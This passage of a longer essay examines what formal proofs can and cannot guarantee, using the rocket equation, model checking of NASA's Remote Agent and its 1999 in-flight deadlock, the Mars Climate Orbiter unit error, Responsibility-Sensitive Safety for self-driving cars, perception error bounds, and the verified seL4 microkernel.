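| Loss to air resistance | about 400 |
| Gain from the Earth's rotation at the equator | about −465 |
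| Total | about 9,100 |

The idealised problem accounts for about 85% of the total Δv (delta-v), the change in speed that the engines must be able to produce. Corrections for a real launch account for the rest. Other estimates of the total are slightly higher, such as the common figure of 9.4 km/s quoted in the discussion *Earth to Low Earth Orbit (LEO), gravity drag and potential energy*.

A second piece of mathematics shows how much propellant that takes. Suppose a rocket of mass m, far from any planet, throws a small mass of exhaust dm backwards at speed v_e. The exhaust gains momentum v_e·dm in one direction, so the rocket must gain the same amount in the other:

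m·dv = v_e·dm

Each small gain in speed is therefore v_e·dm/m. If v_e is 4.4 km/s, one kilogram of exhaust adds 4.4 m/s to a rocket of 1,000 kilograms and 44 m/s to one of 100 kilograms. Adding up these gains while the mass falls from m₀ at launch to m_f at the end gives the rocket equation:

Δv = v_e ln(m₀/m_f)

NASA's *Ideal Rocket Equation* derives it in much the same way, leaving out air resistance and the rocket's weight. Weight is easy to add back for a vertical climb, because gravity reduces the final speed by g times the burn time. A 140-second burn loses about 1.4 km/s, which matches Anacker's allowance.

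To find the propellant, the equation can be turned round:

m₀/m_f = e^(Δv/v_e)

Rockets that burn hydrogen and oxygen have an exhaust speed of about 4.4 km/s. With a Δv of 9.4 km/s, the ratio of launch mass to mass reaching orbit is e^2.14, or about 8.5. About 88% of the launch mass must therefore be propellant, and the remaining 12% must include the tanks, engines and payload. Other reasonable inputs give similar answers. NASA's example assumes slower exhaust and no losses during ascent, and also gives about 90% propellant, with roughly 1% of the launch weight left for payload.

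The rocket equation constrains every rocket that carries all its own propellant, regardless of who designs it or how good its pilot is. *The Cold Equations of Spaceflight* (2005), an opinion piece, uses the equation to argue against proposals for reusable rockets that reach orbit in a single stage. It puts the propellant at 92% of the rocket's loaded weight, leaving 8% for everything else. By comparison, it notes that the empty upper stages of the Saturn V Moon rocket weighed about 10% of their loaded weight, without any payload or equipment for returning to Earth.

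Rockets usually get around this problem by dropping empty tanks and engines during the climb. In *Fueling Up*, the astrophysicist Tyson (2005) explains that most of a rocket's fuel goes into carrying fuel for later in the journey, and that engineers invented multistage rockets to reduce this burden. The equation also shows how much staging helps. Suppose a rocket weighs 100 tonnes at launch, has the same exhaust speed throughout and needs a velocity change of 9.4 km/s. In the two-stage version, each stage provides half of that change.

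| Empty weight as a share of each loaded stage | Payload with one stage | Payload with two stages |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 4.1 tonnes | 8.2 tonnes |
| 10% | 2.0 tonnes | 7.3 tonnes |
| 12% | none | 6.5 tonnes |

At 12%, the single-stage rocket ends up about 70 m/s too slow even with no payload. Its designers can learn this before they build anything, and the two-stage designers can learn that their rocket will still be able to reach orbit if it misses its weight target. The equation gives a condition that a rocket must meet to reach orbit, but it can't show either team whether its rocket will explode, and many rockets that met the condition have failed.

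Like Rabin's theorem, the rocket equation depends on its assumptions. An engine that takes oxygen from the air can carry less propellant, and a space elevator, a cable reaching from the ground into orbit, would need no exhaust. Someone whose design does better than the equation allows can therefore be asked which assumption it avoids. This is close to what Beth wanted from Alfonso.

### Remote Agent

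In May 1999, an AI system called Remote Agent controlled the spacecraft Deep Space 1 for about a day, and then for another six hours later that week. Deep Space 1 was a probe launched in October 1998 to try out new technology. NASA's Ames Research Center and its Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) had built Remote Agent to run a spacecraft from goals instead of detailed commands. A planner worked out a schedule, an "Executive" carried it out, and a diagnosis program called Livingstone identified faults and suggested repairs. The system used rules and models that people had written by hand, in the style of 1990s AI.

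*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how a group at Ames used SPIN, a model checker, to examine part of the Executive two years before the flight. The Executive ran many tasks at once, which could conflict if, for example, one needed the camera on and another needed it off. To prevent this, a task had to enter "camera on" in a lock table before turning the camera on. A database recorded the spacecraft's actual state. If the camera then failed, a background program called the daemon was supposed to detect that the table and the database no longer matched.

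The researchers checked two specifications. The first is that a task must release all its locks before it ends. The second is that if a locked condition stops being true, every task that depends on it must eventually stop, either by itself or because the daemon stops it.

Testing is bad at finding violations of rules like these, because the outcome can depend on the order in which tasks take their steps. Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and a tester has little control over which one occurs. A model checker doesn't need to run each order separately. Each task can be at 11 points, counting the start and the end, so the pair can be in only 121 combinations of positions, multiplied by the number of combinations of values the program's variables can take. SPIN starts from the initial state, tries every step that any task could take next, and skips states it has already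 visited. If it reaches a violation, it prints the steps that led there.

Havelund and colleagues reduced about 3,000 lines of the Executive's code to a 500-line model, limiting the number of tasks and conditions to keep the number of states small. Building the model took about 12 person-weeks. The checking took about a week, and each search covered 3,000 to 200,000 states in at most 20 seconds. The team found five errors. Four came from tasks interleaving in unexpected ways, and the fifth was a harmless inefficiency that made some code run twice.

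One of the serious errors was in the daemon. After checking the table and finding nothing wrong, it would check a counter to see whether anything had happened in the meantime. If the counter had not changed, the daemon would pause until the next event. If the camera failed between these two steps, the counter would go up, but the daemon would pause anyway without notifying the tasks that needed the camera. The researchers suggested putting the check and the pause in a critical section, a stretch of code that no other task can interrupt.

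Another error was in the release of locks. The programmers had protected a task against interruptions everywhere except during the release itself, so a task interrupted then could end with its lock still in place. The Remote Agent programmers said they would probably not have found these errors otherwise.

The researchers had not proved that their 500-line model preserved every error in the original 3,000 lines of code. This matters more for any errors they missed than for those they found, which they could check by comparing each reported sequence of steps with the real code. Every error in the model turned out to be an error in the code as well. If SPIN had found nothing, they would have had to trust the bridging assumption that the model left out nothing important.

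### The deadlock in flight

The Remote Agent team also tested the system heavily on the ground. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that the team found and fixed more than 800 bugs in six months, mostly on cheap simulators. They could run only ten tests in four weeks on one of the most realistic test systems. As a precaution, ground controllers or the spacecraft's own fault protection could switch Remote Agent off with a single command.

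Remote Agent took control at 11:04 a.m. on Monday, May 17. By about seven the next morning, it was clear that Remote Agent had not turned off the ion engine as planned. The Executive was stuck. The spacecraft was in no danger, but the controllers ended the experiment after it had achieved about 70% of its objectives.

Two tasks in the Executive were deadlocked, each waiting for a signal from the other. One had checked for a new event, found none and prepared to pause. The event arrived just before the task paused, but the task did not detect it, and the other task then waited for a reply that never came. According to Nayak and colleagues, this deadlock had not happened in thousands of opportunities on the ground.

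This was the same error as in the daemon: the programmers had left an unprotected gap between a check and a pause. SPIN did not catch it because the faulty code was written after the 1997 study had ended, and nobody analysed that code before the flight. The study was meant to try out model checking, and the researchers had neither the task nor the staff to cover the whole Executive. They had described the right repair two years earlier, but nobody applied it to the new code.

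The Ames researchers then tried to find the bug without being told where it was. They received the code on Friday, and one group read it and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. By Sunday morning another group had built a model in Java and found the deadlock with Java PathFinder, a tool that translated Java into SPIN's language. Model checking deserves only part of the credit, because members of both groups recognised the pattern from 1997. The checker confirmed that the deadlock they suspected could happen.

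Even this small model used an unproved shortcut. The real counter could grow forever, which would give SPIN infinitely many states to search, so the researchers made it count 0, 1, 2 and then return to 0. Three events in a row would then look like none. Havelund and colleagues later removed the shortcut with a tool that replaced the counters with facts such as "these two counters are equal". When one counter goes up, the tool computes whether the fact must become false. If the result is uncertain, the checker tries both possibilities. The simplified model may then include behaviour that the real program never shows, but it keeps all the real behaviour that matters for those facts.

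Deep Space 1's managers finished the Remote Agent experiment with the old code, without relying on a proof or installing the patch the team had written. They judged the patch insufficiently tested and thought the deadlock unlikely to recur. This was a reasonable decision because the experiment could be switched off. They ran the code for another six hours on Friday with a contingency plan ready, and Remote Agent achieved the remaining 30% of its objectives. JPL says that it responded correctly to all four faults the team simulated.

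### Mars Climate Orbiter

Four months later, NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter for a much simpler reason than a deadlock. The spacecraft was due to fire its engine and enter orbit around Mars on September 23, 1999. It passed behind the planet 49 seconds earlier than predicted, and its signal never returned.

NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces the loss to a ground program called Small Forces. The spacecraft used spinning wheels to control which way it pointed. Sunlight pressing on its single, lopsided solar panel made the wheels spin faster, and small thrusters had to fire regularly to slow them down. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off course. Small Forces recorded each push in pound-seconds, but the navigation software treated the numbers as newton-seconds. One pound-second is 4.45 newton-seconds, so the navigators underestimated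 every push by that factor. The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected.

Mars Climate Orbiter was supposed to pass 226 kilometres above Mars on its first approach. In the last week, the navigators' estimate fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres, and an hour before arrival it was as low as 110. After the spacecraft was lost, the navigators repeated the calculation with the right units and got 57 kilometres, which was below the 80 kilometres it needed to survive.

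The unit error that led to the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter was in a supporting program on Earth, and it entered the trajectory calculation through a file that the contractor, Lockheed Martin, passed to JPL. A theorem about trajectories could not have prevented the loss, because the equations were correct and gave a believable answer once someone supplied correct numbers. A proof about the spacecraft's own software would not have helped either, because that software correctly used metric units.

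Formal methods could still have caught the error. The written specification required newton-seconds, and the program violated it. A compiler can reject code that adds numbers with different units, and a similar check on the file would have been far easier than anything Havelund's group did with SPIN. The investigators also found no sign of an end-to-end test of the ground software. Verifying the file alone would have been enough to stop this error, but someone first had to recognize that a bookkeeping program could destroy the mission.

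People also missed several chances to notice the problem during the flight. File errors kept the navigators from using the data for four months. Within a week of starting to use it in April, they could see that something was wrong. But they measured the spacecraft's motion from the shift in its radio signal, which reveals movement towards or away from the Earth, and the thrusters pushed mostly sideways. The team discussed the discrepancies by email without filing the formal report that would have required somebody to resolve them. Shortly before arrival they discussed an emergency manoeuvre to raise the path, but had not prepared for one. In a statement after the loss, carried by SpaceNews, NASA blamed the failure to detect the error more than the error itself.

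### The theory that AI lacks

The orbiter's navigators could calculate from celestial mechanics where the spacecraft should be, and compare the result with radio signals that gave them some information about where it was. The two disagreed, so the navigators had a warning months in advance, although they failed to act on it. Nobody can calculate in this way how a trained AI system should behave in a new situation, so there is no prediction to compare with what it does. Remote Agent was also easier to analyse than a modern network, because its programmers had written rules that other people could read and condense, whereas training produces billions of numbers that nobody wrote.

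Spaceflight's history also differs from Yudkowsky's story. Newton published his laws in 1687, 270 years before the first satellite, so no rocket engineer had to choose between launching without calculus and waiting for someone to invent it. The history shows how useful such a theory is to people who have it, but not that people who lack one can find it in time or always need to. Engineers built steam engines for about a century before anyone worked out the basic theory of heat engines. Many boilers burst during that time, and learning this way is acceptable only if the accidents stay small.

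Some of Yudkowsky's readers made a similar objection. One thought that engineers in Alfonso's world could do well enough by fitting a curve to the Moon's movements and a few test flights. That might work near the conditions they had tested. Astronomers predicted the planets' positions fairly well for centuries before Newton by fitting circles to observations, but no one could have used their tables to predict how a rocket would move between the Earth and the Moon. Another reader pointed out that astronauts landed on the Moon at the first attempt, so people can sometimes get a dangerous step right without failing at it first. The astronauts had practised on easier missions, though, and knew that the same laws of motion would apply on the harder one.

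The usual answer is that nobody has built the theory yet, and that the purpose of the work is to build it. Soares (2016) made this argument in *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, two years before Yudkowsky's dialogue. He distinguished the engineering that keeps a rocket from exploding, the choice of a landing site, and the theory needed to plot a course. MIRI worked on the theory, which he thought was still at the stage of asking what calculus is.

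One of Soares's candidates for AI's equivalent of calculus was a theory of logical uncertainty, which would describe how to reason about mathematical statements that one hasn't had time to prove or disprove. The standard theories of rational choice assume an agent that already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no real computer can. Soares worried that researchers who reason with the wrong idealisation would trust a design that goes badly off course, much as people who can only describe straight lines would misjudge a rocket's path. He did not expect an AI to crash because it lacked a theory of logical uncertainty.

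Soares also proposed testing progress by asking whether anyone could write a program that reliably makes as much diamond as possible, given an immensely powerful computer, an automated factory and plenty of money. He thought a solution would complete a large part of the work, because he considered it harder to direct a system reliably at any goal than to move from a simple goal to a good one. That seems optimistic about the second step, since people disagree about what they want from AI and find it hard to write down, whereas everyone agrees where the Moon is.

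The reply is a good defence against the complaint that MIRI's problems look unrealistic, since the cannonball looked unrealistic too, but it gives less support to any particular line of research. Soares admitted that early rocket theorists might have spent their time on the aether, a substance once thought to fill space, without knowing that it would lead nowhere. People accepted Newton's theory because it matched measurements of the Moon, the planets and the tides. Researchers now have far more capable trained networks to measure than they did in 2016, so they could come to trust a theory of AI in the same way, if it correctly predicts how a network will behave in untested conditions.

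## Autonomous vehicles

People can prove theorems about how a driverless car brakes because Newton's laws determine its stopping distance. But the car uses trained neural networks to estimate where other cars are, and people have to measure how often those networks make mistakes. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper by researchers at the driver-assistance and self-driving company Mobileye, proposed a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It proved that a car obeying these rules never causes a collision, provided that certain assumptions hold.

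They wanted a theorem because they doubted that test driving could ever provide enough evidence. They put the risk of a fatal accident at roughly one in a million per hour of human driving, and thought the public would accept driverless cars only if they were about a thousand times safer. At that rate, a company would expect one fatal accident in a billion hours, or 30 billion miles at 30 mph. Any change to the planning software might introduce a new fault, so the company would have to repeat the test driving after every change.

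Even a clean record over such a distance is limited evidence of safety. If a car has fatal accidents at a rate of p per hour, its chance of driving T hours without one is about e^(−pT). A car exactly as dangerous as a human driver therefore has a 37% chance of covering 30 million miles without a fatal accident. To bring that chance below 5%, testers need about 90 million miles, and for the stricter target they need 90 billion. Simulated miles are cheaper, but a simulator that is accurate for one version of the software may be wrong for the next, which might behave oddly and confuse human drivers in a way nobody has modelled.

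### The safe following distance

No car can guarantee that nothing will hit it. A car in the middle lane of a motorway, with others on every side, has nowhere to go if one of them swerves. RSS therefore requires only that the car not cause a collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues took this idea from the legal duty to exercise reasonable care, and they started from five common-sense rules. A driver should not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly, or insist on having right of way. The driver should also be careful where visibility is poor and avoid any accident that can be avoided without causing another.

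Most of their paper turns these rules into geometry. For a car following another in the same lane, the smallest safe gap is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + ρa)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

or zero if this comes out negative. Here v is the speed of the rear car and v_f the speed of the front car. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond when the front car brakes, and a is the most it might accelerate during that time. After that it brakes at a rate of at least b_min, while b_max is the hardest the front car might brake. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the front car.

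Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The first three terms are 15, 0.4 and 124.0 metres, and subtracting the last, 56.3 metres, from their sum gives a safe gap of about 83 metres. This gap depends heavily on the assumed braking rates.

| Assumption | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| As above | 83 m |
| Front car might brake at 10 m/s² | 94 m |
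| Front car might stop instantly | 139 m |
| Rear car can brake at 6 m/s² | 42 m |
| Rear car can brake at only 3 m/s² | 125 m |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observed that motorway drivers at this speed often stay well under 45 metres behind the car in front. A car that allowed for the worst possible braking ahead would be safer but would not fit into normal traffic. They wanted regulators to choose the values, since these define what one driver may reasonably expect of another.

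### Why the rules work

A situation counts as dangerous when the gap is smaller than d. For the next ρ seconds, the rear car may do anything except accelerate harder than a. It must then brake at b_min or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped, and it may not set off again while the situation is dangerous.

The proof works by induction over stretches of driving. The rear car starts from rest in a safe situation. Before it can hit the front car, the gap has to shrink below d, and at that moment the required response begins. By the definition of d, the rear car can then stop in time even if the front car immediately brakes at b_max. Either the gap becomes safe again, or the rear car stops and waits until it is. In both cases the next stretch starts from a safe situation, so the same argument applies, and no stretch contains a collision.

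The same idea covers sideways movement, because two cars collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways at once. It also covers traffic with many cars. Each neighbour sets a limit on how much the car may accelerate, and a car that keeps to the lowest limit satisfies them all. This works only because the rules don't also require a car to speed up when someone approaches from behind, a duty that could conflict with braking for the car in front.

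Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked the argument for following distances with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion. Their proof shows that the place where the rear car would come to rest is never beyond the place where the front car would. It holds under these assumptions:

- The front car never brakes harder than b_max and never reverses. (A car that hits a wall stops faster than any brakes could stop it.)
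- The rear car responds within ρ seconds, and it can always brake at b_min.
- b_min is smaller than b_max.
- The rear car knows the gap and both speeds, and its software follows the rules.

The condition that b_min is smaller than b_max is easy to overlook, since better brakes on the rear car sound like an advantage. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, pointed out that without this condition the formula can give too small a gap. Suppose the rear car can brake at 8 m/s² and the front car only at 4, with the other values unchanged. The formula then gives a safe gap of zero. But for the first half-second the rear car may still be accelerating while the front car slows down, and it needs about 2.4 metres to avoid touching the front car before its better brakes take effect. The formula misses this because it compares only the cars' final positions.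 The 2017 proof had mentioned the condition in passing, so the theorem was not wrong, but an engineer who copied the formula without the condition could have built a car that crashed. Strauss and Mitsch had to write the condition into the statement of their theorem. Koopman and colleagues extended the formula to cover the missing case.

### A wet road

Suppose the car's software uses b_min = 4 m/s², but the road is wet and the car can manage only 3. The car keeps a gap of 83 metres when it needs about 125. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car runs into it at nearly 16 m/s, or 57 km/h. Rain would probably weaken the front car's braking too, but even if b_max fell to 6, the rear car would need about 106 metres. The theorem is still true, because it applies only to cars that can brake at b_min, but the bridging assumption that this car can do so is false.

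Koopman and colleagues listed many other ways for this to happen. Brakes fade when they overheat, tyres wear down, and cornering uses grip that the car would otherwise have for braking. A 5% downhill slope reduces any car's deceleration by about 0.5 m/s². The front car may also have better brakes or tyres than the software assumes. Koopman's co-author Weast worked for Intel, whose Mobileye test fleet was using RSS at the time, so this was partly a developer's own account of the difficulties.

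A car that always assumed it was on an icy hill would stay so far behind the car ahead that hardly anyone would want to ride in it. To avoid this, Koopman and colleagues proposed dividing driving conditions into small regions, each with its own limits on factors such as grip and slope. Engineers can then prove, where possible, that the car is safe within each region, and separately estimate the chance that it has misjudged which region it is in. This confines the uncertainty about the road to one question that they can test.

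### Manheim's argument and his critics

In his 2024 essay *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, Manheim used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) to answer people who thought proofs were useless in the physical world. He did not claim to solve AI safety, and he admitted that he had chosen a largely solved problem. He imagined a car with a formally verified operating system kernel, sensors with known failure rates and a driving system that obeys RSS. Nobody could prove much about the neural networks that do the driving, so a small verified program would check their commands and block any that broke the rules.

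*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a similar arrangement. An ordinary driving system controls the car while the gap is safe. When the gap becomes too small, a switch hands control to a simple program that carries out the required response. The switch returns control to the ordinary system once there is some margin again.

One commenter expected any such gate either to restrict the car too much for it to drive well or to allow actions that nobody could prove safe. Manheim replied that most of the rules just require limiting speed and checking distances. He is probably right about following another car, where the check is a single formula. He conceded that the rule about avoiding other people's accidents is much harder to enforce, but a car can avoid being at fault without it.

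Another critic objected to Manheim's claim that cars following RSS would only have accidents if their sensors were wrong. Manheim changed "have" to "cause" and added exceptions for pedestrians who jump out, illegal acts, meteors and lightning. The critic was right about the original claim, but some of his more specific complaints fit the 2017 paper better than others.

He first said, wrongly, that RSS did not mention pedestrians. He then said, largely correctly, that it assumes they will follow the rules too. For someone standing in a residential street, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume an acceleration of at most 2 m/s² for half a second, followed by braking at the same rate. The person moves 25 centimetres in each phase, so a car must be able to stay outside a circle with a radius of 50 centimetres around their starting point. A child who keeps running leaves that circle after 0.7 seconds.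 At a crossing where the pedestrian has a red light, the car may drive at normal speed, and if the pedestrian steps out too late for it to stop, the car is not responsible. A car may also assume that nobody will dash out from behind a parked vehicle.

Manheim defended this by comparing the car with a careful human driver, who can't avoid every pedestrian either. He thought a system could guarantee that no harm occurred around it only if it controlled everyone else. This is a reasonable way to assign blame, but parents also want to know how often such cars hit children, which can't be calculated from a proof about responsibility. Blame can also be difficult to assign. A commenter asked who causes a crash on a road that the city failed to salt, and noted that Mobileye had promoted its approach partly as protection for carmakers against unwarranted liability.

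The critic also raised the problem of slippery roads. The 2017 paper allows different values for rain, ice and snow, but leaves open how the car should find out which apply. Manheim treated this as a matter for ordinary engineering analysis, where Koopman and colleagues had found many difficulties.

As for perception, the critic pointed out that a car's sensors can work perfectly while its software misreads the layout of the road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had anticipated mistakes of this sort and proposed three separate perception systems, based on different technologies, that vote on whether a situation is dangerous. Suppose each system has a chance of at most p per hour of missing a danger, and the same chance of reporting one that isn't there. The chance that the majority is wrong in either way is then at most

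6cp²

where c measures how strongly the failures coincide. If they are independent, c is 1. With p = 10⁻⁵ the result is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which meets the target of one in a billion, and testers can estimate p from roughly 100,000 hours of driving instead of a billion.

The method's weak point is its assumption that c is small. The researchers argued that it should be, because radar works in bad weather but can be confused by metal objects, while cameras have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. This is a plausible judgement, but still a judgement. If c is 1, two given systems miss the same danger about once in ten billion hours. Testers would need on the order of a billion hours of driving even to confirm that c is below 10, and the method was supposed to avoid that much driving.

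Tom Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, told Manheim that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because nobody can guarantee that a perception system will recognise unfamiliar objects, such as a new type of scooter. He suggested the phrase "provable safety modulo assumptions" and proposed measuring progress by how much people can reduce those assumptions. Manheim liked the suggestion and renamed his essay.

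### How much error a controller can tolerate

Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois has tried to weaken the assumption about perception. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares the idea to driving with a bad speedometer. A driver who knows the reading is never off by more than 5 mph can avoid speeding by keeping the needle at least 5 mph below the limit.

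In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) applied this to a car that steers itself along a lane. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the car's distance from the centre of the lane and the angle at which it is pointing. A short program then sets the steering. The researchers divided the possible positions and angles into small regions and calculated, for each region, how wrong the network could be before the steering made the car's error worse. They confirmed the results with a model checker for C code.

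Hsieh and colleagues then ran the real network on simulated images and counted how often its estimates stayed within the permitted range. More than 90% did in some regions, but far fewer did in others, especially near the centre of the lane, where the car is already well placed and almost any mistake makes its position slightly worse. They warned that these percentages are not probabilities of safety, because nobody knows how the mix of conditions in the simulator relates to the mix on real roads.

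In *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), Li, Yang and colleagues from the same group studied aircraft that use a camera to land. They simulated an approach from 2.3 kilometres away, using the actual perception software. They proved that the aircraft stays inside a narrowing corridor down to the runway if every estimate of its position and angle is within a certain range of the true value. Their algorithm discards lighting conditions for which the proof fails. It discarded some cases of normal daylight with glare from a low sun, but kept some darker cases in which the sun helped the software find the runway.

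In the remaining conditions, 92.4% of about 40,000 sampled estimates fell within the range. To get from the sampled share p̂ to the true share p, Li and colleagues used a standard inequality, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

With n = 40,000 and δ = 0.001, the correction is 0.9 percentage points, so the true share is at least 91.5% with 99.9% confidence. Strictly, this requires samples that were not used to set the range, and Li and colleagues had fitted the range to these samples. But they also simulated 30 new landings, in which 98.6% of about 30,000 estimates fell within the range.

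All 30 simulated landings stayed inside the corridor. The theorem does not explain this success, because it requires every estimate to be within range, and an average of about 14 per landing were not. The evidence that the aircraft lands safely therefore comes from the simulations themselves, and 30 successes out of 30 are compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%. The analysis was better at identifying dangerous conditions. When the researchers simulated ten landings in the lighting conditions that the algorithm had discarded, eight failed.

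In this work, researchers prove how much error the controller can tolerate and measure how often the network's error exceeds that limit. Li and colleagues acknowledged that the measured rate holds only in conditions similar to those they sampled. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) reduces unnecessary caution by using different error bounds for different situations. Its more realistic example is a one-tenth-scale racing car that senses its surroundings with lasers, a much simpler case than a car on a city street. Quanta Magazine reported that the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing the Illinois group's guarantees on a drone that lands on an aircraft carrier.

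### Standards and miles driven

RSS has influenced how engineers discuss and test driverless cars more visibly than how regulators approve them. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the 2022 standard IEEE 2846 sets out which behaviour a driving system should reasonably expect from other road users. RSS needs such assumptions, for example about how hard the car in front might brake, but agreeing on them does not prove that a car is safe. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses RSS as one of two secondary checks on who was responsible for a simulated crash. The main check is a model of driver braking tied to a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping.

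Another standard, ISO 21448, covers the perception failures that RSS leaves out. It relies on testing many scenarios and on monitoring cars after release. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), the standard also calls for developers of highly automated cars to turn an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into requirements for each component, but it is vague about how.

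Operators can also point to their driving records. According to Quanta Magazine, two taxi companies in San Francisco had together driven 8 million driverless miles by August 2023. At the human rate that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assumed, a fleet as safe as human drivers would average about 0.27 fatal accidents over that distance and have a 77% chance of having none. The US road safety regulator counted nearly 400 crashes, with six deaths, in the ten months to May 2022, but these involved cars with any form of automated control, and the crash rate can't be calculated without the miles those cars drove.

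Mileage is much better evidence about common accidents. Suppose human drivers on the same streets had one injury crash per million miles, or about eight in 8 million miles. An equally safe fleet would have two or fewer over that distance only about 1.4% of the time. An operator whose fleet had so few would have good reason to say, without any theorem, that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The 2017 objection still applies to the rarest and worst accidents, because a car that handles ordinary traffic well may fail in situations it has hardly ever encountered.

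Even if a driverless car obeys Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), most of the case for its safety rests on measurement. The RSS theorem shows that a car that follows the rules won't cause a collision if its perception is correct and its brakes are adequate. Engineers have to establish both conditions by testing, and the theorem doesn't cover harm caused by other road users. The proof's main practical advantage is that it doesn't depend on how the driving network works. If a separate program enforces the rules, a company can retrain the network without proving the braking rules again, although it still has to test whether the new version drives well and whether the car detects what is in front of it.

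## The seL4 kernel and the helicopter that used it

A small program that enforces braking rules on a neural network driving a vehicle can't be relied on if a fault in the network's software can overwrite it. When both run on one computer, the operating system has to keep them apart. Its core, the kernel, runs in the processor's most privileged mode, where it can read or change anything in the machine. The kernel controls when each program runs and which memory and devices it can use.

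Suppose an attacker takes over the program that handles a drone's camera. If the kernel works, the attacker controls the pictures and any messages the camera program is allowed to send, but can't touch the autopilot. If the attacker finds a serious bug in the kernel, they may be able to take over the whole drone. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines, so these systems probably contain thousands of bugs.

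A microkernel is a kernel that does as little as possible. File systems, network software and device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs, each confined to its own memory. Attackers have found critical flaws in commercial microkernels too, but a microkernel can be small enough for people to prove things about all of its main code. Researchers in Sydney completed the first such proof in July 2009, for their own microkernel, seL4. Programs on seL4 hold capabilities, which are tokens that refer to an object, such as a piece of memory, and list what the holder may do with it. A program without a capability for the autopilot's memory cannot even request access to it.

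### From specification to C

Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, describe three versions of the kernel, which they compared in the proof assistant Isabelle.

| Version | Size | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines | What each request to the kernel does |
| Executable specification | 13,000 lines | The data structures and algorithms that do it |
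| C program | 8,700 lines | The code that people compile and run |

The versions differ in how they choose which program runs next. The abstract specification lets the kernel pick any program that is ready. The executable specification keeps queues of ready programs and takes the first one with the highest priority. The C code does the same by following pointers through memory. Each lower version settles choices that the one above it left open, and the proof has to show that the lower version never does anything the one above forbids.

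Let R(a, c) mean that the state a of the abstract kernel matches the state c of the C kernel. The researchers had to prove that

if R(a, c) holds and the C kernel can move from c to c′, then the abstract kernel can move from a to some a′ for which R(a′, c′) holds.

If the two kernels start in matching states, this applies to each step in turn, so the C kernel only ever does what the specification allows. Klein and colleagues proved it in two stages, with the executable specification in the middle. The kernel therefore never crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop, provided the assumptions hold. The system model lets programs running on the kernel do anything with their own memory, so the theorem covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones.

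Most of the work went into invariants, facts that remain true whatever the kernel does. For example, before seL4 reuses a piece of memory, it must check that nothing still refers to the old contents. The researchers proved several facts about the tree that records which capability came from which. Together these facts imply that if the capability for a free region has no descendants, nothing refers to any object in that region. The kernel therefore needs only one quick comparison instead of a slow search of the whole machine.

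Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, nine of which went into reusable tools and libraries. It came to 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of C. Klein and colleagues expected a second kernel of this kind to need only six person-years of proof. Proof effort grows roughly with the square of the specification's length, so a specification ten times as long would have raised the 11 person-years specific to seL4 to more than a thousand. AI has since made proofs less work to write, as Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) found in *AlphaProof Code* with the messaging app Signal.

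Before the team started serious work on proving the C code, students had used the kernel in several projects and other programmers had begun adapting it to a second type of processor. Those activities revealed 16 defects, and the proof revealed another 144. The ratio exaggerates the advantage of proof over testing, because the kernel was young and a long testing campaign would have found more than 16. The earlier stage of the proof had also led to about 500 changes in the two specifications, half of them because of errors in the design or algorithms. Typical errors were missing checks on what a program asked for, and side effects in the middle of an operation that broke an invariant elsewhere.

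### Integrity, confidentiality and the compiled program

Proving that the kernel's code matches its specification is of little use if the specification lets one program overwrite another. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes further theorems that address this. The first is that no program can gain more authority than the system's access policy gives it. The second, called integrity, is that no program can change data without the policy's permission. These theorems are about the abstract specification, but they also hold for the C code because the code has been proved to match it.

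Confidentiality was harder to prove. It requires that a program can't learn anything about another program without permission, and checking this means comparing two runs of the system. If the other program's secret is 0 in one run and 1 in the other, the first program must see the same thing both times. If an abstract specification allowed the kernel to return any number, a kernel that returned somebody's password would satisfy it. The proof therefore had to remove such choices from the specification, and it also places stricter conditions on how people configure the system.

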